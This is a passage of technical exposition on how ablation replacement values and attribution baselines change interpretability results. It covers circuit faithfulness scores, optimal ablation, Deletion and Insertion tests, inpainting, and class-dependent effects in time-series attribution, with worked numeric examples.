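Zero ablation makes A three times as important as B, while mean and resample ablation both make B twice as important as A. They differ because A's output is a constant 5 plus a part that varies by 1 either side, while B's output has no constant part and varies by 2 either side of zero. Zero ablation counts the constant 5 towards A's importance, and the other two do not. Both rankings are valid, since A contributes more to the score and B contributes more to the difference in score between the two inputs.

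The resample effects are double the mean effects because the corrupted value is as far below the average as the clean value is above it. If the researcher drew the replacement at random from the two inputs, half the draws would change nothing, and the average effects would be 1 and 2, the same as under mean ablation. Noise with an average of zero would leave the average score unchanged for both components, so the researcher would detect neither. These relations depend on the score being a plain sum. Real models have nonlinear steps after most components, so the methods' results can differ in ways that no simple conversion corrects.

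### Six choices behind one faithfulness score

The replacement value is only one part of an ablation. Miller and colleagues list six choices that together define one:

1. **Granularity.** The parts may be whole attention heads and MLP blocks, or something finer, such as neurons.
2. **Component type.** The researcher may overwrite a component's whole output (a node), what one component passes to one other (an edge), or a full path from input to output (a branch).
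3. **Value.** This is the choice in the first table.
4. **Token positions.** The ablation may cover every position or only some.
5. **Direction.** The researcher may destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one.
6. **Set.** The ablation may apply to the circuit or to everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies of circuits and similar mechanisms, and no two had made the same six choices.

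Miller and colleagues then rescored the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues had scored it at 87% by mean-ablating nodes and leaving the circuit's heads intact only at the token positions where the circuit uses them. A score above 100% means that the circuit alone favours the right name by more than the full model does, and a score below 0% means that it favours the wrong name.

Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Ablating edges at specific token positions gave a median score well over 100%, which Miller and colleagues find concerning because that combination best represents what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the model. Ablating at every token position consistently lowered the scores. Using a resampled value instead of the mean as the replacement also lowered them, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.

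Moving from nodes to edges can also lower a score. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in the prompt. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of each selected component than when they kept only the selected connections. A reader who knows only that a study used nodes therefore cannot tell whether its score is too high or too low.

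Smaller details also affected the indirect object score. The original study averaged over a reference set of prompts with three unrelated names, using about seven prompts per sentence template. Miller and colleagues found that the score rose steadily as they enlarged this set. That fits the lower scores under resampling, which is equivalent to averaging over a single prompt. The score was also higher when the repeated name was introduced first ("John and Mary … John") than when it was introduced second ("Mary and John … John").

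The order of averaging matters as well. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher scores on the same runs. An invented pair of prompts shows how this can happen:

| | Full model | Circuit alone | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 83% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
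| Average of the logit differences | 3.25 | 3.0 | 92% |
| Average of the percentages | | | 142% |

Prompt 2 hardly affects the first average but dominates the second, because the full model's logit difference on it is so small.

The scores behind both averages vary widely between prompts. The middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Outliers that large probably reflect a tiny denominator more than anything in the circuit, but the spread in the middle half is harder to dismiss. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that a good average can come from overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others. They advise checking the worst case as well as the average.

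They found similar problems in two other published circuits. One completes the documentation of Python functions, and its discoverers had tested it by resampling nodes. Resampling edges would have given them much less confidence in the circuit, and replacing edges with their mean values might have given them more.

The other circuit is for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model gave roughly 33% accuracy, the same as guessing among the three sports. Resampling the whole model gave 0%. The corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so resampling supplied a wrong answer instead of only removing the right one. The circuit also scored 0% when the rest of the model was resampled. Miller and colleagues add that this does not refute the original study, which was meant to find where the model recalls the fact and had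 not claimed a complete circuit.

### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so when two ablations give different scores, one of the ablations could be wrong. Miller and colleagues tested this possibility on models built with Tracr, which compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so that every step of the computation is known.

One of these models reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are x. For "y, x, z, x, w" the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The model has two layers, but only three connected stages matter: the input, the first MLP block and the attention head in the second layer, which produces the output. The dispute is about the edge directly from the input to that head. From this edge, the program uses only the position of each token.

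Position does not depend on which characters are in the string. The third token is third in every input. The two ablations therefore treat the edge differently:

- **Resample ablation** replaces the edge's activation with its value on another string. The positional information in the replacement is identical, so the output doesn't change, and the edge is not part of the circuit.
- **Zero ablation** deletes the positional information. The head can no longer do its part of the calculation, so the edge is part of the circuit.

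Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three automatic methods for finding circuits in this model. All three methods used resample ablation or an approximation to it, but they were scored against the circuit required under zero ablation, and they appeared to miss part of the true circuit. Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit required under resample ablation instead, and adapted two of the methods to work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

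Even with the whole program available, there are two correct circuits, one for computing the proportion and one for computing it given that positions are already supplied, so the disagreement does not come from ignorance of the model. Miller and colleagues apply the same point to the indirect object task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name.

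They treat some of the other choices as more constrained. A circuit specified as a set of edges should be tested by ablating edges, and one specified at particular token positions should be tested by ablating at those positions.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson instead ask how well the model could possibly have done without the component. They point out that an ablation can hurt performance in two ways. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the damage from the replacement itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or combine pieces of information that never occur together.

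They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information vanished, the sensible output would be 50% for each label, with a loss of about 0.69 (ln 2). If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite, even though the component carried the same information in both cases.

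To keep spoofing small, Li and Janson replace the component's activation with the constant a* that minimises the average loss:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over inputs x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the full model's output, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is the KL divergence between them. There is no formula for a*, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

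No total ablation can give a lower average loss than replacing the component with a*, the constant that minimizes average loss. In any total ablation, the replacement is independent of the input, so its average loss is an average of the losses that different constants would give, and the best constant does at least as well as that average. Li and Janson attribute any loss above that of a* under zero, mean or resample ablation entirely to spoofing, because a* achieves a lower loss without providing any more information about the input.

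Optimal ablation reduces to mean ablation when the output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared error, because the best constant is then the mean. In the worked example above, the best constants are 5 for A and 0 for B. Most components of a real model feed into nonlinear steps, where the mean can be a poor choice.

Li and Janson compared the methods on all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, ablating one at a time on the indirect object task. The matched prompt replaces the names with other random names. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts.

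| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss, median component | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Value from a matched prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the typical component, optimal ablation and matched prompts give nearly the same loss. But on average, matched prompts give more than eight times as much loss as optimal ablation, so the gap must be concentrated in a subset of components.

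The low losses in the table are not evidence for the method, because the proof guarantees that its loss is no higher than that of any other total ablation. The rank correlation is better evidence, because results from the optimal constant could have disagreed with those from matched prompts. But this evidence depends on matched prompts being a good benchmark, and Li and Janson themselves argue that matched prompts leak information about the input.

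Li and Janson also searched for the best 1,000-edge circuit on the indirect object task under each method. Filling in the rest of the model with optimal constants (optimal ablation) gave a loss 32% lower than using matched prompts, 62% lower than using the mean and 88% lower than using random prompts. They then compared Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit with the best ones found by search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of equal size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-built one had losses 84% to 85% lower.

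Li and Janson take this as a sign that the other methods penalise the hand-built circuit for spoofing. That is plausible if the hand-built circuit contains the important parts, which they say is arguable. Someone who doubted the circuit could take the same numbers as evidence that it is far from the best available.

They also repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with an optimal constant instead of adding noise to them. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token of the prompt then recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% under noise. In the middle layers, the effect was 1.7% with the optimal constant and 7.0% with noise. The optimal constant gives a sharper contrast between layers, but that alone doesn't make it more accurate. Noise had also given a sharper peak than token replacement for the MLP blocks in the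 same model.

Mueller and colleagues found that optimal ablation takes too long to run as models grow. The method also rules out some popular ways of searching for circuits, because the best constants depend on which parts the circuit leaves out, so a search would have to fit them again for every candidate.

The fitted constant can also help the model perform the task. It holds no information about a particular prompt, but it can hold information about the prompts as a group, such as that the answer is always a name. A low loss therefore shows that variation in the component's output doesn't matter for the task, but not that the model could perform the task without the component's constant output, which is what zero ablation tests.

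In an outside comparison, Mueller and colleagues searched for circuits with one gradient-based method and varied only the replacement value. They scored each set of circuits by its distance from perfect faithfulness across many circuit sizes, with 0 as the best score. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, matched prompts scored 0.03, the mean 0.29 and the optimal constant 0.30. Mueller and colleagues say they expected matched prompts to win because the scoring also used them, so the gap is weaker evidence against optimal ablation than it appears.

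Mueller and colleagues' benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, which allows a direct check of the edges. On this model, matched prompts came last instead of first. They scored 0.73, against 0.78 for the mean and 0.77 for the optimal constant, where 1 means the method ranks every true edge above every other edge. The differences are small and come from one model. Mueller and colleagues also fitted their constants before the search, while Li and Janson fit them during it, so neither result tests Li and Janson's full method.

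### A finding that held under zero and mean ablation

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) report a result that largely held when the replacement value changed. They tested whether a circuit for one task is specific to that task, using six tasks (addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice colour task and two sets of science questions) and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

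For each of 1,000 prompts in a task, they listed the 10% of the model's parts with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit was every part that appeared in at least half of these lists. They built some circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and others from individual MLP neurons. They scored the parts with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate the effect of patching a part without running the patch.

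They then zero-ablated each circuit and measured two things on 200 new prompts:

- **Necessity** compares ablating the circuit with ablating a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. It is the extra accuracy lost, as a share of the model's normal accuracy.
- **The specificity gap** is the accuracy a task loses when the researcher ablates its own circuit, minus the average it loses when the researcher ablates another task's circuit.

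Circuits made of whole components were hardly task-specific, since ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but circuits for different prompts shared few neurons.

Li and Subramani acknowledge that zero is an arbitrary value, so they repeated the ablations with means taken over each task's corrupted prompts. For each kind of circuit, this gave 180 pairs of accuracy drops, one for each combination of model, task and ablated circuit. For whole components, the correlation between the drops under zero and mean ablation was 0.97, whichever scoring method was used. For neurons, it was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP.

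A high correlation does not show that the drops were equal. It would still be 0.97 if every drop under mean ablation were half as large. The averages show that the levels were close too:

| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
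| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The main conclusion is the same in both columns. Neuron circuits are far more specific than component circuits, whichever value replaces the ablated parts.

Individual results changed more than the averages. Switching from zero ablation to mean ablation lowered the necessity of RelP neuron circuits from 0.48 to 0.39 in one Llama model and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other. In the base Gemma model, it raised the specificity gap for the same kind of circuit from 17.9 to 29.3 points. The choice of ablation could therefore noticeably change a claim about one model, even though it doesn't noticeably change the claim about all five.

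Li and Subramani also did not run resample ablation, which had twice the effect of mean ablation in the worked example. They kept each circuit fixed and changed only the replacement value used to test it, so the comparison does not show whether a search based on another ablation would have found the same circuits.

### Why a comparison can hold when a score does not

The worked example shows how the choice of replacement can affect a circuit's score differently from the comparison between circuits. Suppose one proposed circuit contains only component B and another only component A. The full model scores 8 on the clean input. A raw score divides the circuit's output by 8, as Wang and colleagues did. A rescaled score, as used by Mueller and colleagues, first subtracts the fully ablated model's output from both the circuit's output and the full model's 8.

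| How the rest is ablated | Raw, B only | Raw, A only | Rescaled, B only | Rescaled, A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 88% | 75% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Resample | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Zero | 25% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Switching from mean to resample ablation lowers both circuits' raw scores, but B stays ahead of A. Rescaling each score against an empty circuit ablated in the same way removes this drop, though in a nonlinear model the match would not be exact. Zero ablation reverses the order because it removes A's large constant output from one circuit's surroundings, while B has no constant output to remove.

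A comparison is therefore stable when changing the ablation method affects both sides similarly. Li and Subramani's random control sets help because ablating any set of components does some general damage. If zero ablation does more of this damage than mean ablation, it does so to the control set too, so subtracting the control's effect removes much of the difference between the two methods.

Their test also disturbs less of the model than a faithfulness score does. They ablated only the circuit, which at the component level was roughly a tenth of the parts. A faithfulness score requires ablating everything outside the circuit, so any peculiarity of the replacement value affects most of the model at once. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting language models to low-resource languages, ran both kinds of test with zeros to check its mean-ablation results. Faithfulness scores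 varied more with zeros, and in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a rival set of heads scored highest for several languages. Removing that set still did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the remaining heads may have helped the rival set by silencing some heads that interfere.

However, results obtained with different replacements are not always safe to compare. In Li and Janson's table, the rankings of GPT-2 small's components under zero ablation and matched prompts had a correlation of only 0.590. This is far below the 0.97 in Li and Subramani, but that figure covers sets of components whose removal often destroys most of a task's accuracy, so the choice of replacement makes less difference, whereas Li and Janson's covers single components, most of which have small effects.

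Larger differences are also more likely to survive a change of replacement value. The specificity gap between neuron and component circuits was more than 20 points with either scoring method, so shifts of several points would not reverse it. For component circuits found with EAP-IG, the specificity gap averaged only 0.7 points under zero ablation and 1.6 under mean ablation. In the base Llama model, it changed from −0.6 to 2.9 points, so a claim about its direction there would have depended on the replacement value.

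A comparison between two methods can also favour one of them if only that method adapts the model to the ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trained models to carry out a task through fewer connections, and filled each removed connection with its value from a matched prompt. The resulting circuits were smaller than those from the best standard search in 30 of 32 settings, with the same replacement used for both. But the training had adapted the models to that replacement, while the standard search left the weights unchanged, so the size advantage may not carry over to another replacement value.

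## Choosing what a missing input feature looks like

Removing part of an input raises the same problem as removing a component inside the model, because something has to replace it. For an image, the replacement, or baseline, may be black, the average colour of the dataset, a blurred copy of the image, random noise or new pixels from an image generator. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that no attribution method is free of assumptions, because each measures importance relative to choices such as the baseline.

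Many attribution methods use a baseline to compute their scores, and the tests that compare attribution methods also use one.

### Deletion and Insertion

An attribution map gives every pixel a score, and two methods can produce very different maps for the same prediction. Researchers usually compare maps with two tests, Deletion and Insertion, which use only the ranking of the pixels.

In Deletion, the researcher replaces the top-ranked pixels of the image with the baseline, then the next-ranked ones, and records the model's output for the predicted class at each step. With a good map, the output falls early. Insertion starts from an image that is all baseline and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so with a good map the output rises early. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define both scores as averages over all the steps:

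Deletion = average over k of f(image with the top k pixels replaced)

Insertion = average over k of f(image with only the top k pixels kept)

Here f is the probability of the predicted class. A good map has a low Deletion score and a high Insertion score. For text, the tests use words or tokens instead of pixels. Every image in either test except the original consists partly or wholly of baseline, so the scores depend on how the model responds to the baseline as well as on how good the map is.

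### A linear model with three top features

The baseline affects the result even in a model simple enough to work out by hand. Let f = w·x, with weights w = (1, 3, 2) and input x = (5, 1, 2), so the output is 5 + 3 + 4 = 12. The table gives the change in output when we remove each feature on its own.

| How the feature is removed | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
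| Set to zero | 5 | 3 | 4 | Feature 1 |
| Set to its mean, with means (4, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 | Feature 3 |
| Add uniform noise from 0 to 1 (expected change) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Feature 2 |

With a constant baseline b, feature i contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). If b is zero, this is the amount the feature adds to the output, and feature 1 adds the most. If b is a typical input, feature 1 contributes little, because it is nearly as large there and so explains little of what sets this input apart. With added noise, the contribution is the weight times the average noise of 0.5, whatever the input value, which measures how sensitive the output is to each feature. All three answers are correct, so a researcher has to decide which quantity "important" means.

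Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove two general results of this kind for linear models. With a zero baseline, the best Deletion score goes to any method that ranks features by weight times input. Four well-known methods do so in a linear model:

- Gradient-Input multiplies the gradient of the output by the input.
- Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.
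- Occlusion removes one feature and measures the drop.
- RISE averages the output over random masks that leave the feature visible.

They state that the best methods under added uniform noise are Saliency, which is the gradient alone, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. In a linear model, both rank features by weight.

The noise result has a sign problem because adding noise between 0 and 1 to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, whereas setting a feature to zero lowers it in the example. The map that removes the smallest weights first then gets the lowest Deletion score, because it delays the rise. The next table sums the output over the three steps for three removal orders.

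| Removal order | Zero | Mean | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 (largest contribution against zero) | 10 | 22 | 41 |
| 3, 2, 1 (largest contribution against the mean) | 13 | 17 | 42.5 |
| 2, 3, 1 (largest weight) | 14 | 18 | 43 |

The order by weight comes last with noise, although it should come first according to the proposition. It would come first if the researcher counted only the size of the change, not its direction. The order that comes first with noise also comes first with zero, but only because of the numbers in this example. The broader conclusion still holds that the best ranking depends on the products wᵢxᵢ with the zero baseline and on the weights alone with noise.

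### Eleven baselines on image classifiers

Picard and colleagues also scored more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using 11 baselines. Five of the baselines were single colours, such as zero or the average colour of the dataset. Two were noise, two shuffled the pixels, and two scrambled part of the image's frequency spectrum.

Under Deletion, the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline. The same happened with a vision transformer (ViT), a model that processes an image as a sequence of patches. A researcher promoting a new method could therefore choose a baseline that puts it ahead.

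Insertion gave much steadier rankings on ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues think this is misleading. At each step, they measured how unusual the image was for the model by the distance between its internal activations and those of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the Insertion score came from off-distribution images, while most of the Deletion score came from fairly normal ones. They argue that because Insertion starts from a strange image, the best score goes to whichever map gets the model out of that state in the fewest steps, whatever the baseline. On the ViT, Insertion depended more on the baseline.

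If they are right, agreement across baselines is weak evidence when all the baselines share a defect. For example, comparing eleven baselines that are all unrecognisable images may only repeat the same test.

### Removing information without creating a strange image

Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove the information in a region, which they measure by how far the model's logits fall, while keeping the image close to the model's usual inputs. None of the usual baselines did both well. The more information a baseline removed, the further off-distribution the images were.

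A patch that looks empty to a person can carry information for the model. When given an image consisting only of a baseline, ResNet50 confidently predicted a class for most of the baselines tested. Anyone can run this check before using a baseline. If the model classifies a plain grey image as a particular object, then greying out pixels adds evidence for that object as well as removing evidence for the original class.

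In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues argued that a drop in performance after removing pixels might come from the lost information or from the strangeness of the altered image. They therefore removed the top-ranked pixels from the training images as well, and retrained the model before measuring the drop. Retraining makes the altered images resemble the training data, but it takes a lot of computation and tests a different model from the one the maps explain. In 2022, Saachi Jain and colleagues described how blanked-out regions can push a classifier towards unrelated classes, which they called missingness bias.

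The size of the bias depends on training. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared two ResNet50 models. When they filled random patches with the average colour, the standard model quickly lost confidence in the right class. The other stayed confident even with much of the image covered, apparently because it had been trained on heavily altered images and had learned to ignore blank patches. The same baseline can therefore disrupt one model much more than another, so a baseline that worked in an earlier paper needs checking again on a new model.

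Picard and colleagues build a separate baseline for each model. They search for an image that brings every activation in the model's second-to-last layer to zero, so only the last layer's fixed bias terms contribute to the output. To keep the image fairly natural, they hold the strength of each spatial frequency at its dataset average and adjust only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall. The image doesn't depend on the photo being tested, and it looks quite different from one model to the next. It removed more information than the standard baselines while staying closer to the training data.

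Some of this success follows from the design, because an image that produces no activations in the second-to-last layer is bound to do well on a test for low logits. Picard and colleagues also acknowledge that the search may fail to find the best image. A better trade-off doesn't establish that Deletion now picks the right attribution method. Establishing that would require a model in which the important pixels are already known.

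### Combining the two scores

Blücher and colleagues try to fix the score instead of the baseline. They ranked several standard attribution methods in 40 set-ups, which combined five ways of filling a patch, four patch sizes and the two ResNet50 models. Removing the most important patches first, as in Deletion, gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first gave 23. The second test produces the same images as Insertion, in reverse order, because it removes the top-ranked patches last.

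They trace much of the disagreement to how far a baseline lowers the probability of the right class when patches are removed in random order. Suppose that this probability averages 0.8 under random removal. A perfect map could improve on this by up to 0.8 in Deletion, where the lowest possible score is 0, but by only 0.2 in Insertion, where the highest is 1. With a harsher baseline that averages 0.2 under random removal, the two limits swap. A mild baseline therefore leaves more room to separate good maps from bad ones in Deletion, and a harsh baseline leaves more room in Insertion.

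Their combined score, the symmetric relevance gain, is Insertion minus Deletion. The score for random removal cancels out, and the maximum is 1 with any baseline. Across the 40 set-ups, the combined score gave only 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less across set-ups. For one method, the variance fell from 0.0110 and 0.0128 on the separate tests to 0.0005 on the combined one.

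Picard and colleagues repeated this with 10 baselines and 12 attribution methods on ResNet50, and found that the combined score was as unstable as Deletion and Insertion. They suggest the earlier study left out baselines that remove a lot of information. That may be right, but the number of methods also matters, because methods with similar scores swap ranks easily and a list of 12 has more of them.

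The linear example gives a further reason to expect instability. Adding up the outputs for both tests and subtracting gives these combined scores:

| Removal order | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 8 | 12 |

The order that ranks first with a zero baseline ranks last with the mean. The linear baselines differ in which features they damage, and the combined score can correct only for how much damage a baseline does overall.

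Blücher and colleagues found that Shapley values, which average a patch's effect over many combinations of other patches being present or absent, beat the faster, gradient-style methods even when the baselines changed. They scored the methods on the combined measure using a fill that extends the surrounding pixels. Shapley values computed with the same fill scored 0.47, those computed with the worst-performing alternative fill scored 0.40, and the best gradient-style method scored 0.35. Using the same baseline for the map and the test therefore raised the Shapley score by up to 0.07. A comparison between a method that uses a baseline and one that doesn't should include a run with mismatched baselines, since matching them gives the first method an advantage.

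### Filling the gap with generated pixels

An image generator can fill a removed region with plausible content, a technique called inpainting. Of the fills that Blücher and colleagues tried, inpainting with a diffusion model disturbed the classifier least. In a ViT, which can accept a shorter sequence, it also matched the effect of leaving patches out of the input, including the effect on the model's internal activations. Patches cut from other photos did badly, even though every patch was real, apparently because their content contradicted the rest of the image.

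Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use inpainting in a test called stratified inpainting:

1. Find the classifier's second choice for the image.
2. Blank out the top-ranked 10% to 50% of the image, in patches.
3. Have the generator Stable Diffusion fill the gap, with the name of the second-choice class as its prompt.
4. Give the map credit only if the classifier switches to that class.

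This excludes changes to an unrelated class, such as when the model labels a photo a "jigsaw puzzle" after some pixels are removed. Cohen and colleagues compared the test with older ones by measuring the gap between the average attribution method's score and a random map's score, on a scale where the best and worst methods are 1 apart.

| How the test alters pixels | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
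| Deletes them | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blurs them | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Uses the mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Inpaints towards the second choice | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

On a ViT, blurring and the mean colour worked about as well as inpainting. On the three models in the table, SmoothGrad ranked first in the older tests, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad ranked first with inpainting. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had benefited from its scattered maps, since altering isolated pixels all over an image makes it unlike the images the model was trained on.

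The test may also have the opposite bias and favour compact maps, because it works in patches to avoid isolated pixels, which Stable Diffusion fills poorly. An attribution method gets credit for a successful switch only if its new map points to the altered area, so the test partly measures the method's consistency with itself. Stable Diffusion must also be able to generate the second-choice class, which limited the test to 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for ResNet-50 and VGG.

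Picard and colleagues raise a more basic objection. If a classifier recognises huskies only by the snow behind them, a correct map ranks the snow first. But when deletion removes the snow, the generator fills the gap around the husky with snow again. The output barely changes, so the correct map gets a bad score. When deletion removes the dog, the generator may replace it with more snow, which adds evidence for "husky". Picard and colleagues also show two quite different maps, one made of random pixels, that lead to almost the same reconstruction and would therefore get similar scores.

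The dispute reflects two meanings of "missing", which Sarpong and Commey distinguish. Marginal removal replaces a feature without regard to the rest of the input, while conditional removal replaces it with values that are likely given the rest. Suppose that features A and B are always equal and the model reads only A. Marginal removal of A changes the output, but conditional removal does not, because B determines the replacement value. A then looks irrelevant even though the model depends on it entirely. The two kinds of removal agree in general only when the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels never are.

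Inpainting is useful for testing whether a region adds anything to what can be inferred from the rest of the image. It is a poor choice for detecting a shortcut such as the snow, because the generator has learned the same association as the classifier. The prompt in stratified inpainting helps somewhat because it specifies a different class, but the generator can still include snow.

### Averaging over baselines

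A simpler response is to average the scores from several baselines. Schinagl and colleagues did this with black, the mean colour and a blurred copy, and also reported each baseline separately. They compared ten attribution methods on 50,000 images with a ViT. Under Deletion, the methods ranked the same with all three baselines, except that two neighbouring methods swapped places between black and the other two. The scores varied much more. Integrated Gradients, for example, scored 0.156 with black and 0.227 with blur.

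That does not necessarily contradict Picard and colleagues, who saw large reorderings on a ViT as well, because the two studies used different baselines and compared different attribution methods. Black, grey and blur all replace detail with something smooth, while the wider set included noise and shuffled pixels. Stability across three similar baselines is weak evidence of stability under a different kind. Even among these three, the ranking was less stable on another score, the average loss of confidence when a map masks out the background. One method came first with black and blur, and a different one with the mean colour.

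Averaging scores across baselines still leaves the result dependent on which baselines were chosen. In the linear example, averaging the Deletion scores for zero and the mean gives 16, 15 and 16 for the three orders. A single baseline of (2, 0, 0), halfway between the two, would give the same scores, so the researcher has implicitly chosen a third baseline. Listing the results for each baseline separately, as Schinagl and colleagues do, lets readers see whether the average hides a disagreement.

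### Words

A researcher can delete a word from a text and close the gap. This avoids choosing a replacement but may leave an ungrammatical fragment. Replacing the word keeps the length but adds new content. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) therefore advises comparing attribution methods under identical perturbations.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* uses replacement throughout. Using the same perturbation for every method makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show whether another perturbation would have changed which method performed best.

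In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared two ways of removing input tokens, using seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They repeated this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The method's win rate is the share of these random sets that its chosen tokens beat.

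One example uses the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", from which the attribution method picks "gorgeous" and "seductive". The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 for the full text and 0.50 for an empty text.

| | Delete the rest | Replace the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
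| Share of the signal kept | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

The share kept under deletion is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or about 0.79. The same two words count as "faithful" under deletion and "weakly faithful" under replacement.

In the full experiment, the largest gap came from attention scores in a Llama 3.2 model on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, which is worse than chance. A Qwen model on the same task had win rates of 77.3% and 77.5%. Switching between deletion and replacement moved 5 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset across the 55% line that Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence. Most verdicts therefore stayed the same, and the median gap on short texts was only 1.7 points, but the deletion result alone would not have shown that the Llama case was fragile.

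Deletion tended to give higher win rates than replacement on short texts, but replacement gave higher ones for most models on long film reviews. Basu and Chakraborty think that deleting most of a long review leaves the model too little to work with. Researchers therefore can't assume that either method is generally more conservative.

Comparing against random token sets matters as much as using a second perturbation. With deletion, attribution methods did worse than random tokens in 18 of 56 cases, often because a gradient-based method ranked function words such as "a" highest. A raw score can hide this failure. Basu and Chakraborty also found no detectable correlation between win rates and overlap with the words people marked as important. That weakens one argument for stratified inpainting, whose developers showed that 22 participants strongly preferred the maps it ranked first. People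 may prefer a map that matches their own reasoning over one that matches the model's reasoning.

### Time series, and baselines that favour one class

A baseline can also work for one class and fail for another. Suppose a classifier of engine vibration data has learned that a flat signal means "normal". Replacing the key part of a recording from a faulty engine with zeros changes the prediction, so the attribution map looks good. Doing the same to a normal recording makes it look more normal, so an equally good map looks worthless.

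In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found such differences between classes across four datasets and two model architectures. The differences were often largest for the perturbations with the best overall scores, so choosing a baseline by its average score can favor one with large differences between classes. Baer and colleagues attribute the differences to the classifier having learned to associate particular values with particular classes. This could also help explain why other researchers, who had earlier tried 16 perturbations, found that on most datasets no more than 60% of the samples changed their predicted class.

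To expose the effect, they subtract a penalty from the average score. Their basic score is the gap between the curves for removing the least and the most important points first, which is the same idea as Insertion minus Deletion. For two classes, the adjusted version is:

adjusted score = average score − α × ½ |score for class 1 − score for class 0|

The researcher sets α between 0 and 1. If a method scores 1 on one class and 0 on the other, and the classes are equally common, the average is 0.5, but the adjusted score with α = 1 is 0. The penalty doesn't show whether the map or the baseline caused the weaker class's low score, so the separate class scores are worth reporting too. They also guard against distortion from unbalanced data. If 90% of the samples in this example belonged to the class that scores 1, the plain average would rise to 0.9 without any change in the maps.

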